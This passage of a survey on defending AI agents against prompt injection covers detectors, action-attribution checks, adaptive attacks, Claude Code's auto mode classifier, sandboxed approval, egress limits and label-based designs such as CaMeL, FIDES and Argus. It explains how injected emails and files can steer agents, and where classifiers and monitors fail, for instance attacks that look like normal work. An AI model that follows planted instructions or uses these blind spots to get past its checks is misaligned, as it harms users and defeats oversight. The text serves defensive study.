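Attack success, including partial successes, fell by 75 to 77 percentage points to about 11%. The attacker had written the planted text for an unguarded agent, so the test doesn't show how the guard would perform against an attacker who could see which messages it blocked and rewrite them.

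Such an attacker might do much better, because AgentRedGuard mainly learns surface features. Dingeto and Leeney explain that the attacks in their benchmark share features such as wording that imitates audit logs or compliance notices. The guard caught 99.2% of 133 attacks on services it hadn't seen in training. It caught a smaller share of the attacks written by models from other companies, 85.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

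Four existing open-source detectors did far worse on the 133 attacks. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught none. The best, from the company Protect AI, caught 9.8% and wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless results. None of the four had been trained on injections in tool results. *INFUSE* also found that classifiers designed for chat did poorly on attacks planted in an agent's surroundings.

AgentRedGuard takes about 39 milliseconds to check a tool result, and it raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n (the rule of three). Here that limit is 3/110, or 2.7%. At that rate, an agent would lose two or three of every 100 harmless results it read.

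Other detectors have reduced agents' usefulness much more. Tests by He and colleagues covered six detectors on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no attack. The agent completed 58% of its tasks without a detector and between 33% and 54% with one.

### Checking what caused a tool call

He and colleagues' own defence, AttriGuard, examines the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text. Suppose a hostile email has led the assistant to request an email to the attacker. Before running the call, AttriGuard does the following:

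1. It copies the conversation so far, including every action the assistant has taken, and has a model rewrite the tool results so that they no longer give orders. A command to send a report, for example, becomes a statement that the text calls for a report to be sent.
2. It gives the rewritten version to the agent's model and sees which tool calls the model requests next.
3. If the model requests the same call again, the original goes ahead. If it requests the same tool with different details, such as another recipient, a model acting as a judge decides whether the original call fits the user's request.
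4. If the model doesn't request that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The reply to the supplier should pass this test because the user asked for it, while the email to the attacker should fail because only the planted instruction called for it.

With the AttriGuard defence in place, none of the fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against any of the four models tested. Without it, the strongest of these attacks succeeded about 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. It beat rival defences in 25% to 82% of cases under the same conditions. Raising the limit to 500 tries did not increase its success rate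 against AttriGuard on Gemini.

Every successful attack made the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can pass for useful research in almost any task, so the attacker could hint that the site had more information instead of ordering the agent to go there. AttriGuard is therefore weakest when the attacker's goal looks like part of the user's task.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a benchmark entirely from attacks on decisions that the user's task already requires. In one example, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence that cites a false refund policy. The agent still resolves the dispute, as its user asked, but refunds too much. In their tests, a defence that restricts which tools the agent can use only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. They did not test AttriGuard, but it might not do much better, because its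 rewriting removes orders but is designed to keep factual statements, including false ones.

Running the model twice also makes the agent slower. In tests under attack, the average task took 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini and 41 instead of 14 with Llama. Agents mostly completed about as many tasks as before, but Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20 percentage points on the travel tasks, some of which need 18 tool calls. In a long task, the two runs have more chances to differ for reasons unrelated to the attack, and AttriGuard then blocks legitimate calls.

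The researchers also used a stricter setting against the adaptive attacker than in their main tests of usefulness. This setting probably makes only a small difference to usefulness, since it reduced the share of completed tasks from 71% to 68% in a separate comparison using GPT-4.1-mini.

### When attackers adapt

A defender usually has to publish or deploy a defence first, and an attacker can then study it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special prompts, extra training and detectors, and the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 proved robust.

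The attackers included automated systems and more than 500 people in an online contest. When the contestants and an automated search attempted the same scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. A defence that stops an automated attacker may therefore still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that most criminals lack, including large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence scores. Security researchers do this because a defence that works only while attackers don't understand it won't last. The results show that none of these defences can guarantee safety, but they don't show that 90% of ordinary injections would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

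Newer models have done much better against adaptive attackers. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran four such attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded in more than six of 97 scenarios (6.2%). They contrast this with four of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, which adaptive attackers beat at least 95% of the time. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because the two studies used different attackers and numbers of tries.

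### Asking the user to approve

Many agents ask for the user's approval before they run a command or change something. The user knows the task and can refuse anything that doesn't belong to it. But this works only if the user reads the requests, and people who see dozens a day tend to stop reading them, a problem security specialists call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. At some point, 62% of users have switched permission prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about running commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

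In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shall We Approve?* that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns Claude about likely injections.

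To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

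| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If auto mode had checked every command and the testers had then reviewed those it allowed, the testers would have caught only six more dangerous commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. Another 110 would have got past both. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

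The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study also covered commands that were obviously dangerous. In a data-flow attack, where only the recipient's address is wrong, both the person and the classifier would have fewer signs of an attack to detect.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study. That matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, warned that it might sometimes block harmless actions and could add some cost and delay. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

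Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

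Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test models against prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a similar automatic reviewer in Codex.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%, so a higher rate is unlikely. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

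3/720 = 0.42%

But repeated runs of one scenario aren't really independent. In the extreme case, all ten always end the same way, so the test provides only 72 independent observations:

3/72 = 4.2%

The exact calculation gives 4.1%. The upper limit is therefore between about 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the repeated runs vary. At 4%, about one scenario in 25 would be vulnerable.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to attacks by someone who has studied auto mode. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. This made it a fixed test, of the kind that Nasr and colleagues consider misleading.

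The test also shows little about how much auto mode contributed. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The reviewer in Codex had more attacks to stop, and it reduced attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

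A test by the safety company Apollo Research is a better measure of auto mode's classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, the rate fell to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied.

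### Commands that hide what they do

Anthropic's staff were very confident about auto mode. Shortly before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic said in a public conversation with Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Another employee, Thariq Shihipar, later joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The announcement is more cautious, saying that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

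Willison replied on August 8 that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. He agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but said it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

Willison's main example was a malicious software package. A project's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing the code. The request is common and the command looks ordinary, but the program steals all the data it can reach. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

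Wu and colleagues later tested a similar problem with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a program that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program, so an approver that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart. With six existing approval systems, harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. Systems that judged by text tended to block the dangerous and safe versions alike.

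The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. A model then reads a report of what the command did and decides whether that fits the user's request. If it doesn't, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of their safe counterparts.

This supports Willison's argument about approvers that read only commands, but it doesn't directly measure Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran auto mode, one of the six systems, with another company's agent model and an OpenAI model as the classifier. Caper's approach suits coding better than email, because software can restore a deleted file but can't take back a message that has reached a stranger.

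The targeted attempts in which Rehberger got past auto mode also fit Willison's concern. In an August post, Willison (2026) first described them as a way around auto mode's protection against prompt injection. Three days later, he agreed with a reader that this wasn't quite right, because Claude had never followed a planted instruction but had run ordinary-looking code in an environment that contained a hostile file. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger concluded, and Willison agreed, that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, so that a mistaken approval can do less damage.

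## Can limits on permissions and data flow break the chain?

Even if a hostile email has deceived the email assistant and the model issues a request to email the contract to the attacker, ordinary software still controls whether that request runs. That software can enforce a fixed rule that blocks such emails.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

The simplest limits apply least privilege, giving the agent only the access it needs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and preferably less. They also favour tools that do only one thing. For example, a tool that only searches for files is safer than the standard "find" command, which can also run programs on the files it finds.

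The email assistant's developer could limit it in several ways, each of which leaves something open:

- *Narrow credentials*: the file-search tool logs in with an account that can open only the supplier's folder. An attacker can still steal what is in that folder.
- *Read-only access*: the assistant can read files but not change them, so the contract keeps its delivery date. The assistant can still copy the contract into an email.
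- *Fixed recipients*: the mail tool refuses any address outside a list that the user controls. An attacker can still change what the people on the list receive.
- *Separate sessions*: the assistant handles each correspondent in a new session, with only that correspondent's files. A stranger's email then never shares a context window with the contract, unless one session saves notes that another reads.

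The developer has to build these limits into the account or the tool. If they appear only in the model's instructions, an attacker may be able to override them.

A developer can also narrow the permissions for each task. In one defence, called Tool Filter, the model chooses the tools that the user's request needs before it reads anything else, and then loses access to the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Attacks succeeded 152 times without the filter and 20 times with it. But removing tools can't stop data-flow attacks, which use only the tools the task needs.

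### Blocking the way out

Another option is to let the agent read what it likes and control what leaves. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared this with telling the model to be careful. They put a secret in an agent's context window and asked the agent to summarise a web page, in which they had planted an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. They ran each defence 30 times:

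| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 67% |
| Both the tags and the instruction | 57% |
| A list of approved domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the agent was still fooled into trying to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt, which protected the secret.

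The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so the weak results for instructions may not apply to current models. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the low attack success rates against recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 suggest the opposite. The attacker's server was also clearly not on the approved list, so the test doesn't cover approved domains that pass data on to an attacker, which is how data left Superhuman and Claude Cowork.

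OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter, optional version of this control, which the company launched for organisations in February and extended to personal accounts on June 4. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and restricts images in replies. These restrictions would block ShadowLeak, the attack that stole data from Gmail through Deep Research.

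OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting doesn't prevent. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let even a trusted app write anything an attacker might see, such as the public pull request in the GitHub attack. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

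Willison (2026) linked the setting to the lethal trifecta and thought it looked really good. It removes most of the outward communication that the trifecta depends on, without relying on a model to detect attacks. But it also removes much of what makes ChatGPT an agent, and OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

### Deciding what to do before reading

An agent that must act on the outside world can instead choose its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

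| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
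| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text. | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which can call a reading model. | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. | Influence whatever happened before the removal |

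How much usefulness an agent loses under these limits depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on the contents of a stranger's email. A coding agent would lose far more. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, it sees only a strictly formatted description of what outside code offers, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no examples or explanations. It never sees the code or documentation itself.

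### How CaMeL works

The most influential of these designs is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in his earlier design. Suppose the user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so they can't change its plan. But the reading model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

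CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a check on the data:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program lists the tool calls and says which results go into which later calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter asks the reading model. This model has no tools, and it must return a value of the expected type, such as an email address.
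4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record where the value came from and who may read it. A value that the program derives from the notes inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. If Bob's supposed address is unknown, the software can ask the user.

CaMeL's interpreter still can't determine whether the address is correct, but the labels show that the address came from the notes and not from the user. The compiler in Hardy's confused deputy case lacked this kind of information.

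### What CaMeL stops, and at what cost

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival defence, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 (61%). The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may explain some of the gap.

Tool documentation can also affect CaMeL's score. An ordinary agent works out the format of a tool's result by looking at it. CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that handles the result before the result exists, so it needs a description of the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information and that CaMeL isn't reasonably useful without it. Developers can add it with modest effort, once for each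 set of tools.

CaMeL also uses more computing power than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The perfect security score is weaker evidence for the label checks than it seems. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and under CaMeL every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. Either the separation of the two models or the models' own resistance was enough to stop the attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to measure what the labels add, so the argument for the labels rests mainly on the design. If the labels and policies are correct, the interpreter will block a forbidden call whether or not anyone has tested that attack.

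### FIDES: letting the planner look

CaMeL's planning model can't change its plan after seeing a result. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relaxes this restriction with a planner that works step by step, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also read the text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the software blocks any consequential action that requires a trusted decision.

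The planner can also learn a little about the text without reading it. For example, it can have a separate model give a yes-or-no answer on whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. These are the shares of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

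| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planner, completed 50% with the checks, recovering 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the loss is probably smaller today.

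With the checks on, no attack broke the policy. The researchers had made this easier by marking as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. A company setting up its own agent doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

### Successors in 2026

Newer systems extend these designs. CaMeL checks each call as it happens, and *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it starts. *Language-Based Agent Control* also lets the model that reads untrusted text call tools, but labels restrict which ones it can use after reading that text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a full plan, with alternatives for different situations, before it sees the screen. A second model then reads the screenshots, and a further check stops the run if it finds signs of an attack.

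The policy can also be very simple. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that blocks outgoing email once both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the agent's context window, much as Meta's Rule of Two would require. The attack failed in all five trials with the rule and succeeded in all five when the only defense was a warning in the prompt. The agent completed its legitimate task every time. This is only a demonstration, since it used five trials per condition and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

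All these systems control the agent's tool calls, so developers have to rebuild the agent around them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence placed instead in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network.

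Argus works out which files and servers a request covers using only what the user typed, not anything the agent has read. A request to fix a test, for instance, covers reading and changing files in that project's folder. If a program started by the agent then tries to send data elsewhere or change other files, the kernel holds the operation until Argus has checked it. Argus also tracks secrets. Once a program has read a password file, neither it nor any program it passes data to can automatically contact a server that the user didn't name. When Argus finds a violation, it ends only the offending program, and the agent can try another way.

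In Google's Antigravity, a block on the file viewer failed because a terminal command could open the same file. Enforcing the block in the kernel addresses this weakness, because both the viewer and the command go through the kernel to open files.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if it worked in any run. Argus cut the attack success rate from 97% to 39% with GPT-5.1 and from 8% to zero with Claude Opus 4.7. Across four models, the attacks failed in 74% of scenarios on average, and the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points. With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61% of the attacks and completed 98% of tasks, while CaMeL stopped 55% and completed 77%. However, in 15 of the scenarios the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design.

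Argus did worst when an attack resembled normal work. In attacks through files, search results and web pages, three of the four models were safe in only 20% to 47% of scenarios. Reading a file or requesting a page involves the same kernel operations whether the user or an attacker prompted it, so Argus uses a language model to decide the unclear cases. The kernel enforces those decisions reliably, but they can be wrong. Argus would also help an email assistant less than a coding agent, because messages to a supplier and to an attacker both go to the same mail server.

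### A policy for the email assistant

Suppose a developer rebuilds the three-tool email assistant with separate planning and reading models, as in CaMeL. A small policy for it could have five rules:

1. The user's request is trusted. The text of every email is untrusted, and so is any file that someone else helped to write.
2. Every item has a list of permitted readers. For an email, these are its sender and recipients. For a file, they are the user and anyone the user has shared it with.
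3. Anything made from several items is untrusted if any of them is untrusted. Only people on all the items' lists may read it.
4. The assistant may always read the inbox and search the files.
5. The assistant may send an email if the decision to send it came from the user's request and the address came from that request or the user's address book. It may also send an email if every recipient is already allowed to read everything in it. Otherwise, the software blocks the email and asks the user.

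Rule 5 combines two policies from Costa and colleagues. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later Microsoft study by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), also lets a tool send data out if either policy is satisfied.

In the first request, the user asks the assistant to send the supplier's contract to the address given in this morning's message about it. An attacker posing as the supplier has sent a message.

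1. The planning model writes a program from the request: read the inbox, extract the address, find the contract and send it.
2. The program reads the inbox. The attacker's message deceives the reading model, which returns the attacker's address. The interpreter labels this address as untrusted.
3. The file search returns the contract. Its permitted readers are the user and the supplier.
4. The interpreter checks rule 5 before sending. The address came from an email, so the first condition fails. The attacker is not one of the contract's permitted readers, so the second fails too. The software blocks the email.

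The program followed the user's plan exactly, and only the labels stopped the theft. If the message had really come from the supplier and given the supplier's usual address, the second condition would have let the contract through without a question. A supplier who had just changed address would have caused a false alarm.

In the second request, the user asks the assistant to send Dana, a colleague in the address book, a summary of this morning's messages about the delivery. An attacker's message gives a false delivery date and gets the reading model to leave out the real date from the supplier.

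1. The planning model writes a program: read the inbox, summarise the messages and send the summary to Dana.
2. The reading model produces a summary with the false date. The interpreter labels it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter checks rule 5. The user asked for this email, and Dana's address came from the address book, so the first condition holds. The software sends the summary.

### What the permitted email can still do

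Dana now has the wrong delivery date, and no rule has been broken. The policy controls who receives the email and why the assistant sends it, but doesn't check whether its contents are true. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a planted instruction makes the reading model return an empty summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a corrupted message could also carry new instructions to a co-worker or the co-worker's assistant. Argus has the same limit. If the user asks an agent to edit a file, Argus isn't guaranteed to stop an attack that makes the agent write false content there.

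The developer could tighten rule 5 so that the text of an email must also be trusted. That would protect Dana, but the assistant could then never send anyone a summary of somebody else's email.

Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose the agent emails one person if a contract is signed and another if it isn't. Anyone who sees which email goes out learns whether the contract is signed, even if neither email mentions it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly but not this kind of inference. They argue that ruling it out would block nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such defences, accepts that systems often weaken their guarantees in this way to stay usable, and advises reviewers to check exactly where they do so.

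### How labels spread

Rule 3 makes labels stricter as the assistant combines items. Suppose the user and the supplier may read the contract, and the user and Dana may read the budget. A note comparing the two has these permitted readers:

{user, supplier} ∩ {user, Dana} = {user}

Only the user may read the note, although most of it might be harmless for Dana to see. The assistant can still send it to her if the user explicitly asks, but the labels alone don't permit it. After enough steps, the user may be the only person allowed to read nearly everything the assistant produces. Security researchers call this label creep.

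In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass data to one another. Some tool calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received it was labeled sensitive from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent with that label.

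This share depended on how the agents were arranged. With five working agents, four sensitive calls out of 20 and a coordinator in the middle, it was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal arrangement, because data passing through the coordinator left its label there. Direct links between the agents avoided this. Using more agents also reduced the spread but created more links to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents have 10 and 20 have 190.

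Labels still spread even under the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels, which means somebody or something must judge when a label is no longer needed. Their simulation used no language model and counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it shows how labels spread but not how much work a real agent would lose.

### Who writes the rules

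The policy for the email assistant is short, but it depends on accurate lists of permitted readers. If the user once shared the contract folder with everyone in a large organisation, the policy will let the assistant send the contract to any of them. A company with 50 tools would also need to write rules for each and update them as the tools changed.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people have to write and maintain the system's policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI, but this requirement worries him. He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's system of access permissions hard to understand, so he doubts that ordinary users could manage something similar. He hopes for good default policies and a clear interface.

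### Whether the costs are worth paying

Kolluri and colleagues argue that benchmarks are unfair to these defences because the unprotected agent acts without asking anyone, while real products often ask the user before each consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available.

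Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But that approval covers any instruction an attacker has hidden in the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can be reliably secure, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs and accepting that each will do less.

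The argument against these limits is that much of an agent's value comes from acting on what it reads. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read in only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, but in 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, and the researchers count these failures as intended. But a user who wanted a bill paid would find that the assistant couldn't do it. Since the newest models already resist nearly all attacks in some tests, that user might reasonably prefer to risk an attack.

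That choice makes sense for drafting a reply, but much less for sending private files or moving money, where one success in 1,000 attempts may be enough for an attacker. Developers could let an agent read, summarise and draft freely, and apply strict rules only to the few actions that could be harmful and hard to reverse. The bill-paying agent, for example, could read any invoice but pay only into bank accounts the company already has on file, and a person would have to confirm a new account by telephone. An attacker could still get the agent to pay a false invoice, but the money would go to a supplier the company knows and could ask for a refund.
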